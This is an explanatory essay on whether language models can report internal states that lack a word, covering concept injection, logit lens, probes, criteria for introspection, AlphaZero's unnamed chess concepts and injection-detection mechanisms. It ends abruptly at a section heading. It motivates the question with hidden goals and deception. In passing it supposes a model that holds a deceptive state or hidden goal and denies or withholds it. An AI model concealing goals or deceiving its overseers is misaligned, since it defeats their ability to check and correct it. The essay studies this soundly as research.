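# Whether Language Models Can Report Internal States That Lack a Ready Verbal Label

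## Internal states, self-reports and the worry about what goes unsaid

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. People can ask a model how sure it is of an answer, how it reached that answer, or what it is trying to achieve. A reply about the model's own internal state or dispositions is a self-report. The internal state is the pattern of numbers the model holds while it processes text.

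A language model reports its internal states in words, but those states are patterns of numbers, and some may have no matching word. A model may have a word for the pattern that represents bread, for example, but none for another pattern that affects its answers just as strongly. If self-reports favour states that are easy to put into words, they could leave out states that matter for safety, such as an unintended goal or a plan to mislead.

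Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that humans and machines form different concepts. Their example is move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move surprised top players, and the program may have used a general pattern for which humans had neither a concept nor a name. Hewitt and colleagues largely grant that a longer description can stand in for a missing word, but reply that such descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine with other ideas. Given this concession, the worry requires only that some states have descriptions so long or unfamiliar that a model does not produce them when asked.

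### From text to numbers and back

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This list has 1,600 numbers in the largest version of GPT-2 and usually several thousand in newer models.

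The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Neither block replaces the vector. As the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) sets out, each computes an update and adds it to what was already there:

new state = old state + attention update + feed-forward update

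Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Each token position has its own residual-stream vector, a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. The numbers in these vectors, like the other intermediate numbers in the network, are called activations.

To get from its last layer back to words, the model multiplies its final state by the unembedding matrix, a fixed table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, which is high when the final state points in the same direction as that token's row. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

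The model produces every self-report through this step, one token at a time. Information in the middle layers can affect the output only after later layers convert it into a preference for some tokens over others. The model may never mention much of this information. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives examples of what models represent internally, including the part of speech of the current word, the length of a line in characters, and the fact that the current conversation is an evaluation. A running count of characters could affect where the model breaks a line without the model ever mentioning the count.

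### Reading and changing an internal state

To check whether a self-report is true, researchers need another way to know the internal state. One way is to put something there themselves. They start with a concept vector, a direction in the model's activations that they associate with a concept. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) prompts the model with "Tell me about dust" and records the activations at the token just before its reply. Subtracting the average of the activations recorded in the same way for 100 other words leaves the part of the state particular to dust. A second method subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for another that differs in one respect, for instance a control text from a text in capital letters.

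The first recipe starts from a word, so the vector already has a label. This makes answers easy to score, but it also means the method never produces a state without a label, which limits its use for studying such states.

In concept injection, researchers add the concept vector *v* to the residual stream at a chosen layer while the model processes a prompt:

altered state = state + α*v*

Lindsey tried injection strengths (α) of 1, 2, 4 and 8 across many layers. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The other trials, with no injection, show how often a model answers yes anyway. Models sometimes pass this test but fail it more often.

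The question has two parts that are not equally demanding: detection, which means correctly answering that something is there, and identification, which means naming it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which applies the technique at layer 37 of 62 in Google's Gemma3-27B, explains the difference. Adding a "bread" direction late in the network will unsurprisingly make the model produce the word "bread", but to answer yes or no, the model must in some way register whether its state fits the rest of the context.

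A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to read a state without changing it. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, trained one on activations recorded while models processed positive and negative sentences. Given a new activation vector, the probe multiplies each entry by a learned weight, sums the results and converts the sum into a probability that the sentence is positive. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted from the activations, but as the explainer *J-Space* (2026) points out, the model may not use it. Researchers also choose the question and label the examples, so a probe finds only what they thought to look for.

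The logit lens needs no such question. It takes the state at a middle layer and sends it straight to the unembedding matrix, as if the remaining layers had nothing to add:

token scores = unembedding matrix × normalised middle-layer state

*J-Space* works through an example with a 34-layer Gemma model and the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At the lower layers the lens gives weak continuations such as "been" and "not". From about layer 26 it gives "legs" and "spider", a word that isn't in the prompt, and at layer 29 it gives "eight".

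The logit lens assumes that the middle layers arrange information in the same way as the last one, an assumption that is less accurate for earlier layers. *interpreting GPT*, which introduced the method, cautioned that it shows only part of what is going on. The lens's output is also always a ranking of vocabulary tokens, so it favours states that have a word attached, a bias also suspected in self-reports. A garbled reading is therefore poor evidence that a state has no content.

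### What makes a self-report more than a plausible sentence

Language models learn from human writing, which includes many descriptions of people's own thoughts, so a model can produce a fluent account of its inner workings without examining them. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The reply listed brainstorming, imagery, a rhyme scheme and revision. It also included the claim that Gemini had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. The other steps are less obviously false, but Comșa and Shanahan judge the whole account to be mimicry of how human writers talk.

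A model's report of an internal state can sound true without being true. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, points out that without a record of what happened inside the model, a test gives both kinds of report the same score. Psychologists know this problem from choice-blindness experiments, in which people make a choice, the experimenter secretly swaps the outcome, and some participants fail to notice and go on to explain a choice they never made. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that these experiments work because the researchers recorded the original decision independently of what the participant said. The same paper warns against concluding that all reports are equally bad; researchers need to check which information a given report reflects.

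Lindsey sets four criteria that a model's description of its own state must meet before it counts as introspective awareness.

| Criterion | What it demands | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true of the internal state. | A model claims knowledge that it does not have. |
| Grounding | The description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. | A model correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model, but only because training taught it that sentence. |
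| Internality | The influence of the state on the description runs inside the model and not through text that the model has already produced. | After several sentences about one topic, a model infers from them that it is obsessed with the topic. |
| Metacognitive representation | The model first registers that it is in the state, and the description derives from that. | Researchers stimulate neurons that favour the word "love", and the model completes "I am thinking about" with "love". |

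Concept injection deals fairly directly with the first two, because the researcher knows which concept was injected and can see whether the answer changes with it. Timing matters for internality, so Lindsey counted a success only when the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tightens the scoring further with a task whose correct answer is either "none" or the position of the injection, so nobody has to interpret free text.

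The fourth criterion is harder to test, and Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence for it. The evidence is that the question calls for a yes-or-no answer, and an impulse to say "love" is not by itself a reason to answer "yes". Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, reply that accuracy alone cannot settle the matter, however high it is. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a state passes some threshold. Such a rule could be right every time without monitoring the state as such. They argue that researchers would need evidence about the model's internal organisation to distinguish this rule from monitoring. This is a strong objection to the word "introspection". It matters less to the narrower question of whether a given state can affect what a model reports, because the state would affect the report even under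 a crude threshold rule.

Comșa and Shanahan use a less demanding definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism "through a causal process that links" the two. The model's story about drafting and revising its elephant poem doesn't qualify, since the model's state most likely had no bearing on the story. In their second case, they had Gemini write a sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice of the next token is. A high temperature produces a strange sentence, which leads Gemini to answer "high". This causal link satisfies their definition, but it runs through the visible text, so the report fails Lindsey's test of internality.

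Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think the lighter definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes them and shows them the thermometer. The person can now correctly report whether they have a fever, and a causal chain links the fever to the report, yet nobody would call this introspection. Song and colleagues require the process behind a self-report to be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Aoki and colleagues use hunger as a contrasting case, because a hungry person knows they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to rely on outward signs.

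The stricter view is more useful for states without a verbal label. A model that infers its condition by rereading its own text can detect only states that have already affected that text. To report any other state, the model needs internal access to it.

All of these definitions concern reports, but Lindsey says in a footnote that a model could in principle introspect without any sign of it in its responses. People who can neither speak nor write presumably still introspect, and some animals may too. Lindsey suggests that better tools for examining activations might one day reveal this kind of self-knowledge in models, but limits the experiments to what models put into words. A model's failure to mention a state therefore has at least two possible explanations: nothing in the model registered the state, or something did but it never reached the output.

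Psychologists faced much the same difficulty long before language models existed. Since the 1960s they have studied implicit learning, in which people's performance shows that they have learned something, such as the rules behind strings of letters, but they seem unable to say what it was. To establish this, a researcher must show both that the person has the knowledge and that they cannot report it. The second requirement has caused most of the trouble, because a poor answer may mean that the person has no conscious knowledge, but it may also mean that the experimenter asked about the wrong knowledge or used a test too coarse to detect what the person could have reported. The same possibilities remain when a model answers "no" to a question about an injected thought. Ferrara explains one advantage of studying models, which is that researchers with access to a model's activations can use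 concept injection to set a specific representation and then ask about it, while experimenters cannot do this with a human participant's brain.

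## What it can mean for a state to lack a verbal label

When a researcher injects a concept into a model and asks what it notices, the model may not name the concept. One possible reason is that it lacks a label for the state. This can mean at least five different things, and a researcher would respond differently to each.

### Five ways a state can go unnamed

In the mildest case, no single word names the state, but a phrase would describe it well enough. Mandik (2011), in *Color-consciousness conceptualism*, distinguishes lexical concepts, which correspond to a single word, from phrasal concepts, which take several. Someone who has never learned "vermilion" can still call the shade redder than orange and more orange than blood-red. In a machine example, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting when injected with Lindsey's vector for text in capital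 letters. It didn't name the typographical feature, but a reader could make the connection.

A state is harder to report when the speaker can produce no phrase that distinguishes it from similar states. In *Language, Music, and Mind* (1993), the philosopher Diana Raffman gives the example of a practised listener who can report hearing a major sixth, the interval that opens "My Bonnie Lies over the Ocean", but cannot report which slightly wider or narrower version of it they heard. An exact description may exist even if the speaker cannot produce it. An instrument could measure the ratio of the two frequencies, and a list of several thousand numbers fully describes a language model's activation vector, but neither the listener nor the model gives such an answer when asked. In an example from machines, researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing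 against itself, but could describe them only roughly.

Philosophers who call an experience ineffable often mean more than that it lacks a verbal label. Levinson and Majid (2014) discuss a man blind from birth, for whom no description of red can replace seeing it. He can still understand "the colour of ripe tomatoes", which identifies red without conveying what it looks like, and a self-report likewise only has to identify the state.

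In a third case, the system has a word for the state but stores the state in a form that does not lead it to produce the word. Grammar may be a human example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content*, linguists who follow Noam Chomsky credit speakers with tacit knowledge of grammatical rules. Speakers use this knowledge to understand sentences, but it stays isolated from their other beliefs. Most people lack the technical terms for these rules, but even linguists, who have the terms, must work the rules out from example sentences. A language model's running count of the characters in a line might be similar. The model has words for numbers, but the count may not make it any more likely to answer with the matching number.

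A system may also have the word, and hold the state in a usable form, without having learned that the word applies to that state. A music student who has met major sixths only in written notation can find them on the page but fail to name one by ear until ear training teaches the connection. Models may have a similar problem with arithmetic. Lindsey notes that they can misdescribe the internal mechanisms they use to calculate. Their training text contains many accounts of how people add numbers, but little that would connect an account to the model's own method. The errors alone don't show whether the model lacks practice or holds the information in an unsuitable form.

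Finally, a system may be able to name the state but not do it. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in Lindsey's introspective exercises, and variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals performed better. At least some of the low scores therefore came from a trained tendency to decline.

Different observations would point to each case:

| Case | Observation that would point to it |
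|---|---|
| No single word, but a phrase would do | When the system may answer at length, readers can use its description to pick the state out from close alternatives. |
| No available phrase | The system can tell the state from its neighbours, but readers of its best description choose among them at chance. |
| A word that the state does not drive | The system uses the word when a text supplies the information, but not when only the internal state carries it, and labelled examples do not help. |
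| A word not yet applied to itself | After a few labelled examples of its own states, the system names new ones correctly. |
| Withholding | The name appears when the instructions or incentives change and the state stays the same. |

The results of these tests can be ambiguous in practice. Retraining a model on labelled examples changes its weights, so if it then succeeds, the training may have built a connection that was not there before. Putting the examples in the prompt avoids this problem by leaving the weights unchanged, but the model might then fail simply because it had too few examples. A model trained to avoid refusals may also say "yes" more readily to everything, so researchers would have to check its answers on trials with no injection before concluding that the original model had been withholding something.

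### Seeing a difference without being able to name it

Several of these tests depend on abilities that are easy to confuse. Discriminating means noticing a difference between two things that are both present. Recognizing means identifying something when it appears again. Naming requires the right word, and describing requires a phrase that lets someone else pick the thing out. A person or a model can have one of these abilities without the others.

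The psychologist Al Bregman (1998) suggested inventing a hundred figures that look like Chinese characters and differ only in the number, angle and position of their short strokes. A viewer given two of them side by side can compare them stroke by stroke, but to identify one shown alone, the viewer must remember the whole confusing set. This gap between comparing and identifying has been measured for musical pitch. According to Block's *Just noticeable differences*, even people with absolute pitch can identify only perhaps 100 pitches but can discriminate many thousands. They are also no better at discriminating pitches than other musically literate people, so being able to name more pitches does not come with finer discrimination.

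The gap between the colours people can discriminate and the colours they can name is the clearest example. Mandik cites estimates of about ten million discriminable colours, compared with eleven basic colour words in English. Memory accounts for much of the gap. Papineau (2015), in *Can We Really See a Million Colours?*, reports that people can distinguish well over a million colour samples side by side, but that when the samples appear one after another, most observers can reliably judge only a few dozen as the same or different.

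Raffman used this gap to argue that people consciously experience more shades than they have concepts for. Mandik sets the argument out with two blues that a person can tell apart side by side but not one after the other:

1. The two blues give the person different conscious experiences, even when they appear at different times.
2. To have a concept of the first blue, the person must be able to remember it when the second appears.
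3. Suppose that people have a concept for everything they consciously experience. Then the person has a concept of the first blue.
4. But the person cannot tell the second blue from the first, and so has not remembered the first.

The last step contradicts the supposition, so the person experienced a shade without having a concept of it. Raffman similarly argues that to learn a name for something by perceiving it, a person has to remember what it looked or sounded like, so people can't learn to name a shade by looking if they can't remember it. Metzinger and Walde note in *Commentary on Jakab's Ineffability of Qualia* that pure red, yellow, green and blue are exceptions, because people can re-identify them.

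Mandik and Papineau both reject the first premise. Mandik suggests that each blue, seen alone, may look just light blue, and that the finer difference appears only when the person can compare them. Surroundings can make the same paint chip look grey or bright yellow, which makes this suggestion less odd. Papineau proposes that the visual system sorts single surfaces into perhaps a hundred categories (a number chosen for illustration) and separately registers how two adjacent surfaces differ. On this view, a friend could describe two samples as both orange, the left one redder, less yellow, less saturated and brighter, and this would give the listener all the information that looking would provide. Colour shades would then be states that a phrase can describe perfectly well.

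The dispute is about how many separate colour experiences people have. Both sides accept that a person looking at the two blues together consciously sees a difference and may be unable to name either shade. A naming test would miss this awareness, so failing to name a state does not show that a person is unaware of it. A person who can tell shades apart may still not have a separate, lasting state for each one. Papineau says that the number of such states depends on how the brain is organised and that neither matching tests nor introspection can easily reveal it. With a language model, researchers can at least record the activations and check whether they contained the finer information when the model gave its coarser answer.

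### Whether "this shade" is already a report

A person who cannot name a shade can still point at it and say "this shade". The philosopher John McDowell used this to answer the claim that experience is more fine-grained than thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that people have concepts such as "that shade", which are exactly as fine-grained as what they see. If so, anyone who can see a shade can report it, even without a name for it.

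The usual reply is that a concept has to outlast the moment of pointing. Mandik describes someone in a paint shop who holds up a chip, says "let's paint our apartment this color", and drops the chip into a pile of similar ones. They may then have no idea which chip they meant. Philippe Chuard challenges this condition by imagining a person who loses all memory of their own life but can still identify a triangle. They cannot say that it is the shape they saw before, yet they plainly have the concept of a triangle. Mandik therefore relies on the weaker generalisation that people tend to remember for a few seconds whatever they have brought under a concept. Other philosophers object that pointing comes too late to explain the experience, because a person has to see the colour before they can pick it out.

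Pointing seems to be a report, but a limited one. "This shade" identifies a color only while the listener can see the sample. The equivalent for a language model would be to indicate where an injection occurred without naming the concept. A correct answer would be good evidence that the model detected the injection, but it would not show what the state represents, which someone worried about a hidden goal also needs to know.

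### Chess concepts that had no name

AlphaZero is a useful test because it learned chess without human games or commentary. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in the program that human players did not already use, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

Instead of starting from a word, Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's own choices. When the program considers a move, it searches through possible continuations and prefers some to others. The researchers took a continuation that AlphaZero chose and one that it judged worse, and recorded the network's activations at each step of both. They then looked for the simplest vector *v* that separated the two:

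minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

Here *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the activations at step *t* of the better and worse continuations. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, so minimising it favours a vector with few non-zero entries. The inequality requires the concept to be at least as strongly present in the better continuation as in the worse one. The researchers reversed it for plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece.

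This produced many vectors, some of them for familiar ideas or for patterns that occurred in only one position. The researchers kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time on positions illustrating the concept. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed the 27.1% of the remaining vectors that patterns from AlphaZero's games did not reconstruct better than patterns from human games.

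Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. At no stage did the researchers show them a label. Counting a solution as correct when it matched AlphaZero's, the four scored as follows:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
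|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters improved from 25% to 47%. Performance rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because there were few participants and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The first round may also have prompted the players to look for stranger moves in general. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared the results with training on random positions, which helped much less. The human experiment had no such comparison, so it is weaker evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts.

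One of the concepts is especially hard to label. In one position, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king before retreating it to the same square, which made a later queen sacrifice possible. In another position, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn advance in front of its own king. The grandmaster could explain why the queen move was useful and called the pawn advance "not natural". On new puzzles for this concept, the same player's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four. Yet the researchers admit that it is not immediately clear what the two positions have in common. Their best summary, roughly that the plan exploits an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, would fit much of ordinary chess.

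The grandmasters could therefore describe individual moves, and sometimes find the right move in a new position, without a name for the concept that connected them. It is less certain whether anyone could have described the concept, because the researchers never asked the players to define it or tested whether a long description could teach it. They also measured novelty by comparing games rather than vocabularies. They point out that any description in existing words will make a concept resemble existing ideas, and that a truly new concept may need a new term.

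*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, reports that in the final round grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments and then chose another. The scoring counted those answers as wrong, although the players had seen the idea. Their comments revealed more than their choices did, which is the reverse of what happens with colour shades.

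### States that the training text may not cover

AlphaZero produces no language, so it cannot describe its own concepts. Language models do produce language, but they learned their words from people describing human lives. The forum post *LLMs might have subjective experiences, but no concepts for them* argues that this leaves a gap in their vocabulary. A model learns the concept of physical pain from text, although its training probably gave it nothing like pain. Any states its training did produce may have no human counterpart, and therefore no word. Later training rewards the model for completing tasks such as writing software, which does little to encourage a vocabulary for those states.

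The post is about subjective experience, but its argument applies equally to internal states that involve none. AlphaZero gives the argument some support, because it seems to have developed concepts that human games do not contain. But a state can arise without human text and still match a human word. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could decode many human chess concepts from the network, even though it was never trained on human games.

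Besides describing human lives, the training text includes technical writing about neural networks, which gives models words such as "activation" and "token" that they could combine into a phrase. One commenter on the post suggests that a model could represent something like a feeling of confidence, which already has an ordinary word. In such cases the model has suitable words, but nothing in training taught it when they apply to its own state. Another commenter doubts that added machinery for reporting would give an impartial view, because it would interpret whatever it received.

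The post proposes giving models access to their internal states and training them to express what they find, though it calls the idea vague. It predicts that models would then insist that some of these states are ineffable. That would be weak evidence, because their training data includes many people saying the same about their own experiences. A model consistently using a new expression for one measurable state, but not for similar ones, would be stronger evidence.

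### "Goal" and "deception" already have names

The states that matter most for safety may already have verbal labels, since words like "goal", "plan" and "deceive" are common in any model's training text. If something lacks a label, it is more likely to be the particular state than its type. Similarly, a person can correctly call a shade "red" without saying how it differs from other reds.

AlphaZero's final goal is easy to state, because it plays to win or at least draw. Schut and colleagues looked for the intermediate aims that lead it to prefer one plan in a given position, but struggled to label them. Similarly, a language model's behaviour could depend on an unusual pattern in what it treats as help. If it said only that its goal is to help the user, its answer would be true but leave out that pattern.

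Deception is a little different, because the general word would often be informative enough. A model that answered "yes, I am misleading you" would give a useful warning even if it could not describe the plan. If it answers "no" instead, the lack of a word is probably not the reason. The deceptive state might not lead the model to use the word "deceive", the model might not have learned to apply the word to its own conduct, it might be withholding the answer, or there might be no deceptive state, and the "no" alone does not show which explanation is correct.

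## Whether models notice nameable concepts more readily

If the lack of a word keeps models from reporting a state, they should notice injected concepts more often when those concepts are easy to put into words. Researchers can test this by injecting hundreds of concepts in the same way and comparing how often a model reports each one. They have found that detection rates vary widely between concepts, but ease of wording explains little of the variation. It may matter more for identifying which concept was injected.

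### The injected-thought protocol

Lindsey's test, which most later studies adapt, has four steps:

1. The researcher makes a concept vector from the prompt "Tell me about {word}", as described earlier. The main list has 50 words, including "dust", "origami", "secrecy" and "bread".
2. In a new conversation, the researcher explains the possible injections, and the model replies "Ok". The researcher then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what it is about.
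3. On injection trials, the researcher adds the vector to the residual stream at the layer it came from. The injection starts at the blank line before the question and continues while the model writes its answer.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the answer. To succeed, an answer must be coherent, say yes, name the right concept, and report the injection before mentioning the concept.

The last condition excluded an answer in which the model first wrote "amphitheaters" and only then said that it had noticed something odd.

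Claude Opus 4.1 did best when the injection came about two-thirds of the way through its layers. At that layer, with an injection strength of 2, it succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

Lindsey tested two other explanations for the model's claims to detect injected concepts. The vectors might have made the model more likely to say yes to any question, so Lindsey injected them during 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model did not say yes more often. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought because doing so let it talk about the concept. Lindsey therefore told the model it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and it still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

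One of the failures is especially relevant to the question of labels because the model used the right word without reporting the injection. After an injection of "ocean", it said that it detected no injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

### Concepts that models noticed and missed

To see whether the kind of concept matters, Lindsey made 50 vectors for each of five categories: famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns, although it had some success in every category.

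*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports more detailed results for Gemma3-27B. The researchers injected 500 concepts from 20 categories, with 100 trials for each, always at the same layer and strength. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 38.2% and a median of 30%. The model detected 55 of the concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 of them.

| | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemma3-27B |
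|---|---|---|
| What counted as success | Detection followed by correct identification | Detection alone |
| Concepts that did well | Abstract nouns such as "justice", "betrayal" and "tradition" | Concrete, distinctive things such as garlic, thunderstorms and scorpions |
| Concepts that did badly | No category scored zero | Abstract ideas such as irony, karma and skepticism, and everyday things such as pillows, silk and mirrors |

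Every concept in the table has an ordinary English name, so having a name cannot explain why Gemma noticed garlic on every trial and silk on none. The two models also seem to notice opposite kinds of concept more readily, which makes a general advantage for either abstract or concrete words unlikely. The comparison is rough, though, because the studies used different word lists and definitions of success.

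A score of zero also applies only to the setting the researchers used. Lindsey found that the best injection strength varied by concept, so Gemma might detect some of the 63 missed concepts at another strength.

Some misses may have occurred because the concept fitted the conversation. After an injection of "irony", Gemma denied detecting anything, but said the question made it feel like a character in a philosophical joke. The researchers suggest the model treated the concept as a natural continuation of its reasoning. Unlike garlic, irony and mirrors suit a conversation about a mind examining itself. This would not explain every miss, since "silk" was also missed but left no visible trace in the answer.

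### Whether closeness to a word explains detection

Names can still differ in how directly a vector leads to them. The Gemma study measures this with verbalizability:

verbalizability = max over *t* of *v* · *W*_U[*t*]

Here *v* is the concept vector, and *t* stands for each way of writing the concept's name as a single token, such as "Bread" or "bread". *W*_U[*t*] is that token's row in the unembedding matrix. The formula takes the dot product of the vector with each row and keeps the highest result. This is the score the concept's name would get if the model sent the vector straight to the output.

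Suppose that vectors have only three numbers, and that the rows for two spellings of a name are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The vector (3, 1, 0) scores 3 with the first and 1 with the second, so its verbalizability is 3. The vector (0, 0, 4) is larger but scores 0 with both, so its verbalizability is 0. It would still score 4 with an unrelated word whose row was (0, 0, 1).

The most prominent figure in the study's discussion of verbalizability is a correlation of 0.605 between a concept's verbalizability and its position along a direction running from concepts Gemma detected less often to those it detected more often. To find this direction, the researchers divided the concepts into 242 that Gemma detected in at least 32% of trials and 258 that it detected less often, then subtracted the average vector of the second group from that of the first. The figure is easy to misread as a correlation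 between verbalizability and detection.

All the correlations below compare rankings, so 1 would mean that two measures put the concepts in the same order and 0 would mean no consistent relationship:

| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Verbalizability and position along the direction | 0.605 |
| Position along the direction and detection rate | 0.607 |
| Verbalizability and detection rate | 0.367 |
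| Highest score for any token in the vocabulary and detection rate | 0.087 |

Concepts whose vectors lead more directly to their names were therefore detected somewhat more often. But the correlation between verbalizability and detection, 0.367, equals the product of 0.605 and 0.607, as one would expect if verbalizability were related to detection only because easily worded concepts tend to lie further along the direction. The researchers built the direction from the detection results, so this is not independent proof, but it suggests that verbalizability explains little by itself.

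The direction seems more related to factual, confident content than to names. The logit lens associates one end with words like "facts" and "knowledge" and the other with words like "confused" and "ambiguous". Prompts about code, science and concrete objects fall towards the detected end, while prompts about abstract concepts or the model's own identity fall towards the undetected end. Steering Gemma along the direction in ordinary conversations made its answers more assertive and less cautious. Concrete nouns may be both easy to name and rich in factual associations, which would make it hard to separate these two properties by correlation.

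The researchers also rotated the vectors of poorly detected concepts towards the nearest token rows in the unembedding matrix to bring them closer to words, but Gemma did not detect them more often. This result and the correlation of 0.087 are strong evidence against the idea that the model detects a vector because it points towards a word.

A weaker version of the bias claim could still be true. The score is only a rough guide to whether the model can name a concept, because the layers after the injection can turn a vector with a low score into the right word. The score also requires a single-token name, which excluded 81 of the 500 concepts. Comparing the detection rates of those 81 with the rest would be a simple further test. More importantly, every concept in these tests has a name, so they only compare concepts that are easier or harder to name.

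### How an injection turns "no" into "yes"

The Gemma study's account of detection helps explain why the concept's name may matter so little. The researchers used transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate a model's feed-forward blocks and break their activity into many small features. They found two groups of features that work against each other.

Gate features push the model towards answering "No". They are most active without an injection, and in ordinary text many of them respond just before a "no", as in "can't say no". They appear mainly in layers 45 to 61. The hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers appear in earlier layers, mostly just after the injection. Each grows more active as the injection gets stronger in a particular direction, and together they suppress the gates. Some respond to subjects related to the injected concept, such as geology for "granite",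 while others respond to interjections and other general properties of text.

The model says yes when weak signals from many evidence carriers together suppress the default "no" enough, and no small set of carriers determines the answer. These signals also partly suppress the "no" for concepts that the model misses. Gemma never detected "monuments", but removing the effect of the evidence carriers made the main gate more active for that concept too. The injection had therefore affected the detection mechanism, but too weakly to change the answer.

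The researchers tested this account by resetting features to the values they have without an injection. They tested identification separately by starting the model's answer with a statement that it detected a thought and letting the model name the concept.

| Features reset during an injection | Detection | Identification when the answer already said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 gate features | 39.5% → 10.1% | 57.7% → 46.2% |
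| About 441,000 evidence carriers | 38.6% → 13.8% | 57.7% → 38.3% |

With the gates reset, the model detected far fewer injections but could still name many of the concepts. A "yes" requires only that something has suppressed the gates, whichever concept did it. To name the concept, the model needs information about that concept to reach the output by another route. Detection worked best when the vector was injected in the middle layers, while identification improved towards the last layers, where fewer steps remain between the vector and the choice of a word.

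*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* notes that transcoders only approximate the model's own calculations, and instead examines attention heads, the units within an attention block, in three smaller models. In its position task, the models chose from ten labelled positions, so they could answer correctly without naming the concept. They chose the correct position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

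Some concepts were still easier to locate than others. Part of the reason was that the main change they produced in the information read by the relevant heads was 1.08 to 1.22 times as large as for harder concepts. The heads' queries, the vectors that determine what a head looks for, showed a larger difference, responding 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly to the change from easier concepts. The task did not require a name, so difficulty finding the word cannot fully explain these differences. The researchers did not directly alter how well the queries matched the change, so they have not shown that a stronger match makes a concept easier to locate.

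A bias towards easy words appears more clearly in what models say after they detect something. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 nouns into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections but correctly identified only 13.9%. Of its 4,733 specific wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%.

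Even excluding guesses of "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more positive than the concepts the researchers had injected. Llama's were too, and they were also more common words. The guesses had no apparent connection to the injected concept, so they seem to reflect which words come easily to the model and give little information about its internal state. Wrong guesses also came sooner than correct ones. In Qwen, they appeared after about 12 words, while correct answers took about 15 words when the concept was injected at the earliest layer tested and about 43 at the latest.

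Two further experiments suggest that naming a concept takes more than detecting an injection. When Lederman and Mahowald inserted the concept's name into the conversation before the question, identification improved more than detection at every layer. When they stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen's detection rate changed little, but at later layers it mentioned the correct concept much less often. Some correct identifications therefore depended on the vector still pushing the model towards the word during its answer.

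These results suggest that a state without a name might still produce a "yes", followed by a wrong or vague description. Someone who counted only correctly named concepts would then conclude that the model had noticed nothing.

### The same concept from a word and from a picture

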